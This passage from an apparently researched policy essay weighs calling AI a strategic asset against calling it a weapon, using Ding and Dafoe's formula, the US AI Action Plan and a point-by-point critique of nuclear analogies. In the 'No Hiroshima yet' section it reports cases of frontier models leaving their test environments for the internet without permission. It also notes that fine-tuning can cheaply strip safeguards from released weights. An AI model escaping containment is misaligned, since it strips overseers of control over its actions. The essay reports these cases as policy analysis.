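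Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their essay because that work is classified and has its own dynamics, though they agree that it is an area of concern. Their argument is about whether civilian systems will escape human control and, partly, whether criminals can misuse them. It is therefore not a reply to Aschenbrenner, who writes about a superweapon held by a military.

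## AI as a strategic asset, and how that differs from calling it a weapon

Someone who doubts that AI is any kind of weapon can still believe that a government should not leave it to the market. Calling AI a "strategic asset" expresses that belief, but officials have called almost anything they wanted to protect "strategic." In the late 1980s, when Japan seemed about to overtake the United States in technology, American agencies, academics and trade associations published dozens of lists of critical technologies. One official panel gave no criteria for "critical" and left the choice to 13 people from government and industry. Analysts who measured trade in "high-tech" industries included cash registers and scales, and found a deficit of $17 billion for 1985 to 1988. Counting only high-tech products gave a surplus of $3.5 billion.

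In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, political scientists then at Oxford, use this episode to argue for a stricter definition. On their account, an asset is strategic if a country will do worse against its rivals unless the highest levels of government attend to it. They express this as a formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or harm that falls on people outside a transaction. Because of it, firms or branches of the armed forces acting in their own interests will handle the asset badly for the country as a whole. Nationalization here means the degree to which the externality helps or hurts one nation relative to its rivals, not state ownership.

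Because the factors multiply, a score near zero on any of them brings the product near zero. An infantry platoon needs machine guns, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so machine guns don't need a president's attention. Basic science is important, and firms underfund it because they can't capture all its benefits, but rivals can read the published results too. If a frontier model hypothetically scored 0.9 for importance, 0.8 for externality and 0.2 for nationalization, the average would be 0.63, but the product would be only 0.14.

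The formula separates assets from weapons more sharply than everyday speech does. It counts something as a strategic asset because firms or individual military services, left alone, would mismanage it, whereas a superweapon is defined by what it can do to the balance of power. Ding and Dafoe note that even nuclear weapons may score low, because states may already take into account all the costs and benefits of having them.

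### Three strategic logics

Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality, which they call strategic logics. The cumulative logic applies where early leaders become steadily harder to catch. Their example is aircraft engines, where development is so expensive and experience matters so much that Chinese manufacturers still lagged behind the leaders in 2020, despite government support. A private firm facing those odds would have good reason to stay out, so a country that wants the industry has to fund it patiently.

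The infrastructure logic applies to things that improve much else around them, so no single user has reason to pay enough for them. Railways did this for American farms and factories between 1850 and 1890. Radar did the same for the armed forces of Britain, which had built it into a complete air defence system. Germany did not get this benefit at first. Its navy began work on radar in the early 1930s and had better sets than the British, but it told the German air force nothing. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected British bombers on their way to a raid, but no fighters went up to meet them.

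Under the dependency logic, the danger is that somebody can cut off the supply of something with few substitutes. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. A British naval blockade stopped the shipments, and Germany might have lost the war much earlier if its chemists had not developed a synthetic replacement.

Oil falls under all three logics, which can conflict. When Winston Churchill was deciding whether to convert the British navy from coal to oil, he knew that oil would make the ships faster and extend their range. But Britain had plenty of coal and would have to import oil from distant countries, so converting the fleet would make it dependent on foreign suppliers.

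### Chips, models, engineers and electricity

AI is not one asset, and its ingredients score differently.

| | Importance | Externality | Nationalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | High | High; all three logics apply | High while few countries can make them |
| Frontier model | High, though people dispute how high | Mixed; benefits spread widely, but private money is plentiful | Low if rivals catch up within months |
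| Trained engineers | High | High; employers pay for skills that benefit the next employer | Medium; engineers can emigrate |
| Electricity supply | High | Fairly high; a better grid helps many who did not pay for it | High; most of the benefit stays in the country |

The rating for chips is Ding and Dafoe's own. Only a few firms can afford to keep up with each generation, better chips improve every industry that uses electronics, and a handful of factories supply both aircraft makers and phone companies. The other ratings apply Ding and Dafoe's definitions to cases they discuss only briefly or not at all, and a reader could reasonably rate some of them higher or lower.

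The frontier model is the hardest to rate as a strategic asset. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project alone involves an investment of $100 billion to $500 billion, so firms do not seem to be neglecting frontier AI. Scientists and small businesses may gain more from a model than its developer can charge them, which is an externality, but foreign scientists gain too. The rating also depends on the country. For one without a leading developer, a model rented from abroad is a supply that others could cut off, much like nitrates in 1914.

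The nationalization score for engineers depends heavily on immigration law. A country that attracts a trained engineer gets knowledge that another country paid for, and a new visa rule can reverse the flow. Ratings can also change over time. Ding and Dafoe list electricity as strategic for the great powers only from 1890 to 1920, after which it presumably became routine. AI may have made it strategic again. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid.

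If these ratings are roughly right, a government that wants to treat AI as a strategic asset should fund chip supply, the grid and training before it subsidises the leading model developers. This is a problem for anyone who uses "strategic asset" mainly to mean those developers.

### What governments do with an asset

A government that thinks it has a superweapon will want a monopoly, secrecy and limits on who may use it, while one that thinks it has a strategic asset will subsidise it, protect its suppliers and encourage as many citizens as possible to use it. The two policies conflict most clearly over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It would be reckless to publish the design of a superweapon, but the US AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends encouraging open models and credits them with "geostrategic value" because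 they could become the world's standard.

Most of the plan treats AI as a strategic asset. It identifies slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as a bigger obstacle to AI than any shortage of models, and calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry. It proposes exporting the full range of American AI technology, from chips to applications, to every country willing to join an American alliance. It also calls high-quality data a "national strategic asset" and recommends building the world's largest scientific datasets.

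Much of the plan's support for data centres and energy consists of letting projects go ahead with fewer restrictions. Agencies are to exempt more data-centre projects from full environmental review, offer federal land for construction, keep existing power stations from closing early and connect reliable new ones quickly. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* lists an order on data-centre permits among the three executive orders that accompanied the plan. Quicker permits for power lines would help many customers at once, which fits the infrastructure argument. Weaker pollution rules for a data centre would create a different externality, because the owner would save money while the neighbours suffered the pollution.

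Some parts of the plan address military concerns. It recommends data centres that can withstand attack by the most capable foreign states, and agreements that would give the Defense Department priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. Those agreements would make a company's data centre, ordinarily an economic asset, a military one in a crisis.

In August 2025 the US government went beyond permits and agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, largely in return for grants it had already awarded. The usual argument for such stakes is that taxpayers who bear some of the risk should share the profits. Intel is also a reasonable candidate under the formula, since very few firms can make advanced chips. A public stake in a model developer would be harder to justify on those grounds, because private investors are already eager to fund the leading ones. Supporters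 could argue instead that the public deserves a share of the profits from a technology that may replace its labour. Either way, the government would gain from a rise in the value of a company it is responsible for regulating.

European plans for "sovereign AI" rest mainly on concern about depending on foreign technology. The phrase usually means that a country or bloc can run AI on computers it controls and under its own laws. In February 2025 the European Commission announced an effort to raise 200 billion euros for AI, including 20 billion for very large computing centres called gigafactories. The US government says American exports will stop rivals from making allies "dependent on foreign adversary technology". A European official can apply the same reasoning to American technology and conclude that Europe should buy less of it.

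Chinese planners have called certain industries strategic for years. "Made in China 2025", which the State Council issued in 2015, named ten of them, and US trade officials mentioned the plan 116 times in the 2018 report that helped start the trade war. RAND reports that China aims to have an AI industry worth $100 billion by 2030 that adds more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. The state supports this goal with an $8.2 billion fund for start-ups and a national network that pools computing power. RAND's analysts found some waste, including poor allocation of chips, but expected the policy to help Chinese firms compete.

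By the summer of 2026 that emphasis had changed little. Culbreth (2026), in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that "China is running a different kind of race", one for widespread use more than for AGI. PBS News' *Workers in China worry over being replaced as they adapt* (2026) reports that AI is beginning to reshape the country's job market, and that some economists believe the state policies behind it might weaken the economy overall.

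### Inventing it or using it

Ding, who now teaches at George Washington University, thinks Washington worries too much about who invents the best AI and too little about who puts it to use. In the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), he contrasts an "innovation sprint" towards AGI with a "diffusion marathon", in which AI spreads through the whole economy over decades. He thinks diffusion will decide national power because sustained economic growth pays for military and political influence in the long run.

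He argues from historical cases. The Soviet Union was a leader in electrical innovation, he says, but by 1970 the United States had spread electricity more widely. Even in the United States, productivity rose only about four decades after the first dynamo, because factories needed further inventions such as the steam turbine. In a 2026 interview with the asset manager UBS, he adds that Britain led in steam power before the United States and Germany overtook it, and that the United States later outdid Japan in computing by spreading computers more effectively. In each case, having many people who could work competently with the new technology mattered more than having the most brilliant laboratories.

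In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, Ding (2023) tried to measure the difference between inventing technology and spreading it. He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries, into those that reflect invention and those that reflect spread. China's average rank on invention was 13.8, close to the American 11.9, but its average on spread was 47.2, compared with 26.9 for the United States. He also counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China.

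These figures are now old, and Ding chose which indicators went into which group. His testimony also repeated a judgement that Chinese language models trailed foreign ones by "years, not months". That judgement soon became outdated when, early in 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released an open model comparable with leading American ones. The release counts against his view of Chinese invention but not against his main argument, because he holds that a country can have excellent laboratories and still spread their work badly.

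The adoption of DeepSeek's model in China partly supports Ding's view. Minval Politika's *Скрытое преимущество США в сфере ИИ*, a Russian summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article, describes early reports of Chinese hospitals and local governments rushing to adopt the model. Within months, analysts had found the adoption shallow and slow. Many smaller hospitals had no systems for collecting the data the model needed, and some still kept patients' records on paper. The article responds to a common view, shared by the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, that China is far ahead in applying AI. RAND also saw Chinese adoption growing quickly across many sectors in 2025. These accounts could both be true if adoption grew quickly from a low base, but good data on how much firms really use AI are scarce. Ding sees almost no meaning in surveys in which 90% of businesses say they use AI.

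He also told the senators that his argument has less bearing on military power and control of supply chains, where being first may matter more. It is therefore only a partial answer to people who expect superintelligence to bring decades of military progress in a few years. If they are right, the race to develop the most advanced AI will be decided before the slower spread of AI through the economy matters. If they are wrong, a country that spent everything on that race will have neglected the schools and small firms that decide the longer competition. In *Diffusion, not just innovation, to determine AI impact* (2026), the economist Lee Jong-Wha offers other countries a more hopeful view, arguing that those that apply AI, and not only the two that lead its development, will determine its economic effects.

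Ding told the South China Morning Post that the Action Plan's passages on slow adoption amount to treating "an ankle sprain while the patient is bleeding out". He told UBS that he worries more about US restrictions on foreign students and cuts to support for higher education, which gave the country much of its advantage over Japan.

### Who benefits from the label

Critics such as the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, say that treating AI as a national asset wins subsidies and exemptions for the largest firms. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives them some support. It recounts that in 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. *White House unveils sweeping plan to "win" global AI race through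 deregulation* (Edwards, 2025) reports that critics made a similar complaint about the Action Plan as soon as it appeared, saying that it did Big Tech a big favour.

The biggest companies will probably gain most from the plan's easier permits, whatever the intention, because they build most of the biggest data centres. But the plan also includes proposals that would help smaller users. One would create a market where start-ups and academics could buy computing power without the long contracts that only large customers can afford. Another would give researchers access to private companies' computers and models.

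Ding and Dafoe's paper supports the critics more than its title suggests. Under their theory, importance alone doesn't justify subsidizing a company. The company also has to show that the market will neglect something the country needs and that rivals won't benefit too. Ding and Dafoe also warn that waste and lobbying can make government intervention more harmful than the market failure it is meant to fix. In 1986 the United States applied the vague label "strategic" to its whole machine-tool industry, including ordinary tools, and persuaded Japan and other countries to limit their exports for five years. The limits also restricted new European suppliers, who were making America less dependent on Japan. Meanwhile the Pentagon overlooked Avtex, the only producer of a rayon fibre essential to missiles and rockets, until the company announced in 1988 that it was closing.

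Another objection is that the word "asset" hides dangers to the public, since people generally want more of an asset. Ding and Dafoe's formula has this weakness. One of their examples is ozone, which scores high for importance and externality but zero for nationalization, because its loss would hurt every country alike. Its strategic level is therefore zero, and an AI system that escaped human control and threatened everybody would get the same score. Ding and Dafoe could reply that they are defining what is strategic, not everything that deserves a government's attention, and they do say that assets with shared benefits may still deserve it. But a government that ranked AI problems by strategic level would put the worst shared danger at the bottom.

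Even someone who cares only about adoption has a reason to want AI to be safe. Ding told UBS that safety concerns slowed the spread of nuclear power, and that more prudent regulation in some countries might have led to wider use. One prominent AI accident could likewise set adoption back for years. He also told the Senate committee that regulating AI would not let China race ahead. Concern for adoption is a good reason to prevent accidents that the public would notice and blame on AI, but a weaker reason to prevent harms that build up slowly or fall on people with little influence, such as the neighbours of a power station that stays open to supply a data centre.

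### Is "asset" the calmer word?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, sees AGI as more than a weapon. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she calls it a "cognitive infrastructure" that could help states predict events and misunderstand one another less. Two countries can both become richer by building infrastructure, which also sounds much less threatening than a bomb.

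The term "strategic asset" still implies rivalry, because in Ding and Dafoe's sense an asset is strategic only to the extent that one nation gains or loses relative to another. The White House introduced its plan as part of "a race to achieve global dominance", even though much of the plan concerns power lines and training schemes. A speaker whose remarks appear on the website of Fudan University in Shanghai reasonably concluded that Washington had moved from restricting China's access to technology towards a contest for dominance over the whole global AI ecosystem.

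Rivals may also be unable to tell whether an asset is peaceful. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same volume as Kreps, point out that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, so checking how a country uses AI would mean looking into its military and economic secrets. A Chinese officer who reads that the Pentagon wants priority access to commercial computing in an emergency has reason to treat every large American data centre as part of the armed forces.

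How much hostility the word brings probably depends on which logic a government has in mind. Ding and Dafoe think the infrastructure logic matters most for AI but the dependency logic has received too much of the attention, especially in debates over chip exports. Under the infrastructure logic, a government trains nurses and small manufacturers to use AI, and no foreign country is worse off. Under the dependency logic, it looks for supplies it can deny to others and fears that others will do the same. Oil was an asset and not a weapon, but Japan relied on the United States for 80% of its oil before the Second World War and attacked Pearl Harbor a few months after Washington cut off the supply in 1941.

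## The comparison with nuclear weapons, point by point

People have compared AI with electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things. According to Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over the rest. But people who use "the nuclear analogy" may mean any of five comparisons, each of which requires AI and nuclear technology to be alike in a different way.

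| AI compared with | Usual conclusion | What has to be alike |
|---|---|---|
| The bomb | AI is a danger on the scale of nuclear war | The amount of harm |
| The Manhattan Project | The government should build AGI in a crash programme | A clear goal, and a state that can gather the experts and keep the secrets |
| The arms race | Rivals will push one another into taking dangerous risks | Each side's fear of falling behind |
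| Reactor safety | A regulator should approve systems before anyone uses them | A way to measure whether a system is safe |
| Nuclear treaties | Countries can agree on limits and check that others keep them | Something inspectors can count, and a danger all sides recognise |

Prominent people have made all five comparisons, and an objection to one may not apply to the others. According to a *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval Politika published in Russian, Elon Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The historian Niall Ferguson argues that the largely unregulated growth of AI has started the most dangerous arms race in history. Altman has suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors, and often cites the IAEA as an international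 model.

### What scholars take from nuclear history

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, selected 43 English-language works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear history or theory. She searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for works that combined AI with terms such as "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace", then checked the reference lists of those that met her criteria to find more. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without really studying a nuclear case, made no recommendations about AI, or only proposed that existing agreements cover particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons.

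This method favours the analogy, because a scholar who thinks we can learn nothing about AI from nuclear history is unlikely to study a nuclear case in depth and so enter the sample. It is therefore not very surprising that the sampled scholars found the comparison useful, but what they used it for is still informative.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. The works on the early development of a technology focus on the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945. The physicist Leo Szilard spent part of that time trying to persuade his colleagues to keep their fission research secret, with limited success at best. Soviet spies got ideas out of the Manhattan Project, even from Los Alamos. Ord infers that rivals would also stay close behind the leading AI developer, and that a developer that put off its safety research until it was nearly finished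 would have almost no time left for it.

Works on international security use ideas about deterrence and arms races. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combine an arms race with a patent race, in which being first matters a great deal. In their model, spending on safety can increase total risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

In the other two areas, scholars look for institutions to copy. Those who write about international agreements discuss the IAEA more than almost any other body, and most also stress its limits. Those who write about domestic regulation borrow from the rules for reactors, which require operators to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set level. They also look at nuclear liability law and systems for reporting accidents and near misses. Hatz finds the scholars of domestic regulation fairly optimistic.

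Writers who compare AI with nuclear technology largely agree about the similarities. Both could transform society, both grew out of scientific breakthroughs, both have peaceful and destructive uses, and both matter to national power. Many writers base the comparison mainly on the size of the possible harm, since few other technologies have threatened the whole world. They also agree about most of the differences: AI is software, private firms build it, it changes very quickly, outsiders find it hard to monitor, and governments do not share a view of its dangers as they did after Hiroshima. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, lists ten similarities and ten differences. Among the differences are that AI is getting much cheaper, can resemble human intelligence and has not yet caused mass deaths. The article concludes that the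 differences matter more.

Hatz replies that such critics overlook three uses of the analogy that don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons. It supplies concepts for thinking about strategy, offers cautionary lessons, and makes bold policies easier to discuss.

Her case is strongest for the concepts. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, applies two games from Cold War strategy to the AI race. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the worst result comes when neither swerves, so a driver who is sure the other will keep going should swerve. The games differ in whether slowing down alone is worse than both sides racing. A president who thinks nothing could be worse than losing to China is playing the Prisoner's Dilemma.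 One who thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would be worse is playing Chicken, and has a reason to slow down even if China doesn't. This distinction is useful whether or not AI resembles uranium.

Drawing cautionary lessons for AI from nuclear weapons requires more similarity between the two than Hatz suggests. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. That failure is a warning for AI only if China would see an American proposal the same way, which seems likely. A difference can also make a lesson stronger. Software is easier to steal than bomb-making machinery, so an AI project with the security of Los Alamos would probably leak more than Los Alamos did.

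The third function requires the least similarity but gives a policy the least support. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy. Anyone proposing an international monopoly on AI chips can cite him to show that serious people have considered such ideas. But governments did not adopt Bohr's idea, and this kind of precedent can make a reckless proposal seem respectable as easily as a wise one.

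### A bomb has one purpose

M. G. Siegler argues in *AI Am Become Death*, written during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, that the comparison is fundamentally flawed because a nuclear weapon exists to destroy, or at most to deter, while even the people most afraid of AI admit that it has good uses. He thinks the analogy makes people on both sides "crazed" and asks them to drop it.

Siegler expects the reply that nuclear technology also generates power, and dismisses it because he thinks nobody is really making that comparison. But Altman makes it when he cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and so do many of the scholars in Hatz's review. Siegler's objection works against the argument that private companies should not be allowed to make AI, just as they may not make bombs. But it doesn't rebut claims about how much harm AI could do, because something with good uses can also cause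 a disaster, as the Chernobyl reactor did. It also doesn't address the comparisons with reactors and the arms race.

In a footnote, Siegler adds that Amodei's remark about North Korea treats Nvidia's chips as the nuclear weapons, although the danger is supposed to come from the AI that people build with them. Comparing the chips with enrichment equipment would have been more accurate and made the same point about exports, though less dramatically.

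Klyman and Piliero make a stronger objection about purpose. They argue that the good and bad uses of AI can't be separated. A country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. The United States therefore has agreements with nearly 50 countries that let them use nuclear energy while aiming to prevent proliferation. But an AI model that helps a chemist find a drug might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Peaceful and military nuclear technology are harder to separate than they suggest, because centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb-grade uranium, which is why the world has argued for so long about Iran's. Still, inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and they have no similar test for a model's purpose. This is a serious problem for a treaty that would permit peaceful AI and ban the rest.

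### Counting, copying and detecting

Only two isotopes, of two different elements, are suitable for the core of a bomb. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace makes this point in a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the report of a roundtable held that February. The IAEA can define how much uranium or plutonium counts as significant, account for all of it inside a country and check that none is missing. Panda argues that nobody can define a dangerous quantity of computing power nearly as well, though some people treat it as the equivalent for AI, because data, training methods and a system's design matter too. For example, a better training method could make a previously harmless number of chips dangerous.

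This weakens any treaty that relies on a fixed limit, but not every treaty that relies on chips. Advanced chips are finite and hard to make, and Klyman and Piliero accept this part of the nuclear analogy, though they reject most of it. Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, thinks checking an AI agreement might be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have already managed, if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods early. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the analogy is a flawed basis for policy in any case, because AI is a general-purpose technology.

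Copying is harder to deal with than counting. A country that helps another build a bomb must move reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders, and intelligence agencies have a good chance of noticing. A thief can carry off a finished model on a few hard drives. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove the safeguards with a little extra training. Chip controls may therefore limit who can train a frontier model, but they would do much less to limit who can run one. If anything, the ease of copying makes misuse more likely, so it is no reason to consider AI less dangerous than a bomb.

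It may also be hard to tell when a rival has succeeded. In 1949, American aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet bomb test. Even then, some senior officials refused to believe the American monopoly was over. Iskander Rehman, in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, doubts that anything like those filters will exist for the first superintelligence. He thinks neither side is likely to know when the other has built one, and that people may take some time to recognise what they have.

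Treaties and deterrence both depend on one side noticing what the other is doing, so the comparison with nuclear weapons is much weaker here because AI progress is harder to observe. The comparison with the arms race still holds and is more worrying, because a government that can't see how far its rival has got may assume the worst. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans wrongly concluded that the Soviets were far ahead in missiles.

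### Private companies and public projects

The US government started the atomic bomb project and oversaw all of it. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* treats this as the most crucial fact, and concludes that the project and AI development are "polar opposites". Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. At the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, several participants complained that Washington's habit of invoking the Manhattan Project obscures the fact that the government isn't the main builder of AI and cannot rely on secrecy or direct control. The roundtable's report puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion and current investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion.

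These facts show that the AI industry is not a Manhattan Project, but they don't rule out the government starting one, as some people want. Siegler's reply to those people is that a state project wouldn't work now because AI moves too fast and governments move too slowly. The original project also relied on companies such as DuPont, which built and ran some of its largest plants under contract.

Private development of AI doesn't weaken the comparison with reactor safety, because private companies run most American reactors under licenses from a public regulator. The comparison is weaker on testing. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail, but roundtable participants described AI models as "spiky", very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, and thought the science of testing them was still young. A regulator could demand proof of safety before a model's release, but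 much of that proof would currently be poor.

Because private companies control AI, Gibbons thinks a more apt nuclear comparison is between the head of an AI company and an American president. The president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the company head can release a model that other people may eventually use to hurt millions. She grants that the company is not launching something that could kill multitudes in half an hour. But a president who decides against a first strike has prevented one, whereas an executive who holds back a model may only delay the harm until a competitor releases a similar one. Gibbons's comparison therefore supports rules that bind every company more than it supports putting more people in charge of each.

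### How fast the effects arrive

Some critics think AI moves too fast for the nuclear analogy, and others think it moves too slowly. The first group argues that technical progress might make an international agency out of date before its first meeting, because the agency would take years to negotiate. This is a fair objection to copying the IAEA, but not to comparing AI with the early nuclear years, when governments also had institutions designed for an older world.

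One objection to the comparison is that AI's effects may come more slowly than those of nuclear weapons. More than 300 American bombers took part in the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945, and that August a single bomber destroyed Hiroshima. Japan surrendered within days. Panda and Rehman, who both cite Ding, suggest that AI may spread slowly, as electricity did. If so, people who expect AGI to change the balance of power overnight are relying too heavily on the example of 1945.

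Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack think that much of the damage from AI has already begun. In their CISAC article on nuclear winter (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), they blame AI for disinformation, political polarisation and fake media that weaken people's shared sense of reality. They add that comparisons with a sudden nuclear attack ignore what scientists later learned about how a nuclear war could damage the climate and the food supply.

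Nuclear winter is a good model for harm that spreads through connected systems, but it is an odd choice for reassuring people, because it could kill more people than the explosions that caused it and would still begin with a sudden attack. Polarisation is a real harm but hardly comparable. The article also appeared before AI agents could do much on their own. The intrusion at Hugging Face took only three days, so some AI harms can arrive quickly even if most don't.

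Slow and uneven effects also make it harder to say what winning an AI race would mean. *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) argues that the United States and China are competing in many separate fields, with no single finish line. This is a good objection to the idea that whoever gets there first wins everything, but it does not refute Ferguson, who fears the competition itself and warns that its dangers will not go away by themselves. One difference between AI and nuclear weapons supports him. Extra warheads add little once a country can destroy its enemy, but Klyman and Piliero think the advantages of AI do not level off in this way, which would leave AI rivals with no natural point at which to stop.

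### Whether defence is possible

Because no country can reliably block a large nuclear attack, governments have tried to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small. Unlike a bomb, an AI model can help a hospital protect itself, because staff can use it to find flaws in their software before criminals do. A treaty that confined advanced AI to a few countries would also take it away from defenders, which is a strong objection to such a treaty. The objection is weaker in biology, where the attacker probably has the advantage. Strict limits on models that help design pathogens could make sense even if the same limits on models that find software flaws did not.

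Rehman makes a similar argument about armed forces. AI might find submarines and mobile missiles, as Aschenbrenner expects, but it could also help to hide them, for instance with swarms of underwater drones that imitate a submarine. He thinks that decisive leads may be brief and hard to measure. If he is right, AI is less like the "absolute weapon" than its admirers and critics suppose. The arms race would still continue, because each side would have to keep paying for better sensors and decoys.

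Some nuclear safety devices are worth giving to an enemy. Klyman and Piliero describe how the United States shared permissive action links, coded locks that restrict access to nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, has called for an AI equivalent. In a study of nuclear safety cooperation included in Hatz's review, Ding found that such sharing becomes harder as the technology becomes more complex, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. A government can explain the idea of a coded lock without explaining the warhead, but it may be much harder to explain how to control a frontier model without revealing how to build one.

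### No Hiroshima yet

Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and AI has caused no comparable destruction. The essay in Minval Politika discusses the recent cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got out of their test environments and onto the internet without permission. These cases worried Washington, but they did no large-scale damage and were remote from most people's lives, so the essay expresses doubt that they can create enough lasting political pressure for a system of oversight.

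Even so, there is plenty of alarm about advanced AI. In late 2026 Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported a warning by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that "Superintelligence is arriving". Representative Yassamin Ansari responded that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Szilard and Bohr also warned about the bomb before anyone had used it, but their warnings did not produce a treaty.

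Hiroshima did not quickly produce an international agreement on nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan failed, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, argue that the treaty became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Hiroshima did lead governments, for a few years, to seriously discuss ideas that would normally have seemed naive.

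The lack of an AI catastrophe is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears, but the nuclear history is discouraging for anyone who wants an AI treaty. Even the destruction of a city was not enough to produce a treaty without a shared interest in restraint, and the United States and China may not have one. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task and should come first. Countries can model domestic AI rules on those for nuclear reactors without waiting for a catastrophe like Hiroshima, though most have tightened their reactor rules after accidents.

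### Electricity, industry, biology and hacking

Critics of the nuclear analogy usually have a replacement in mind, and the same differences can test it. The ratings below are rough.

| | AI | Nuclear weapons | Electricity | Industrial Revolution | Biotechnology | Cyber tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Almost anything | Destruction | Almost anything | Production | Mostly medicine and farming | Attack and defence |
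| Scarce material | Chips | Uranium, plutonium | None | None | Some pathogens | None |
| Copying | Easy once weights are out | Hard | Slow | Slow | Organisms reproduce, but the work takes skill | Easy |
| Main builders | Companies | States | Companies and states | Companies | Universities and companies | States, companies and criminals |
| Effects | Disputed | Immediate | Over decades | Over generations | Days to decades | Minutes to months |
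| Defence | Depends on the field | Very weak | Not relevant | Not relevant | Slow | Fair |
| Founding disaster | None yet | Hiroshima | None | None | None | None |

Electricity matches AI best on purpose and private ownership. So does the Industrial Revolution, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel prefers as a comparison. Neither helps much with misuse, because an AI model can be stolen by copying a file and could give one person the skills of a virologist, while power grids and steam engines pose no such risks. A minister who thought only of electricity would do well at encouraging adoption but would probably neglect security.

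Chakravorti (2026), in *Foreign Policy*, thinks people make these two comparisons by reflex and should consider AI alongside nuclear weapons. The similarities he lists are systemic risks, a need for coordination, and early years of brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions. Most of the objections above don't apply to his version of the analogy, because it depends on how governments and investors behaved, not on what a bomb is made of. But speculation and inadequate institutions are just as typical of the railways, which ruined many investors in the 1840s. Brinkmanship is the only distinctively nuclear item on his list, and it is a feature of the arms race.

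Cyberspace is the closest match to advanced AI on copying and detection. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) argues that AGI would be an information technology, which has a military effect only when someone connects it to hardware such as a jet or a water plant. Dumbacher separates "kinetic" technologies, such as aircraft, chemical weapons and nuclear fission, from "non-kinetic" ones, such as the internet, radio and automation. She finds that non-kinetic technologies have had informal cooperation at best, while several kinetic ones have binding treaties, and she sees no reason why AGI should be an exception. She adds that people also compared earlier information technologies with nuclear weapons, and that scholars judged those comparisons misleading.

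Dumbacher's own tables contain exceptions to her pattern. She lists radio as non-kinetic, but the International Telecommunication Union's radio regulations bind its member countries. The only control she names for autonomous weapons, which she lists as kinetic, is a political declaration. The radio rules probably work because every country suffers when signals interfere, so an AI agreement might depend more on shared interests than on whether the technology is kinetic. Her argument is still a good reason to doubt that an AGI treaty would be easy to reach.

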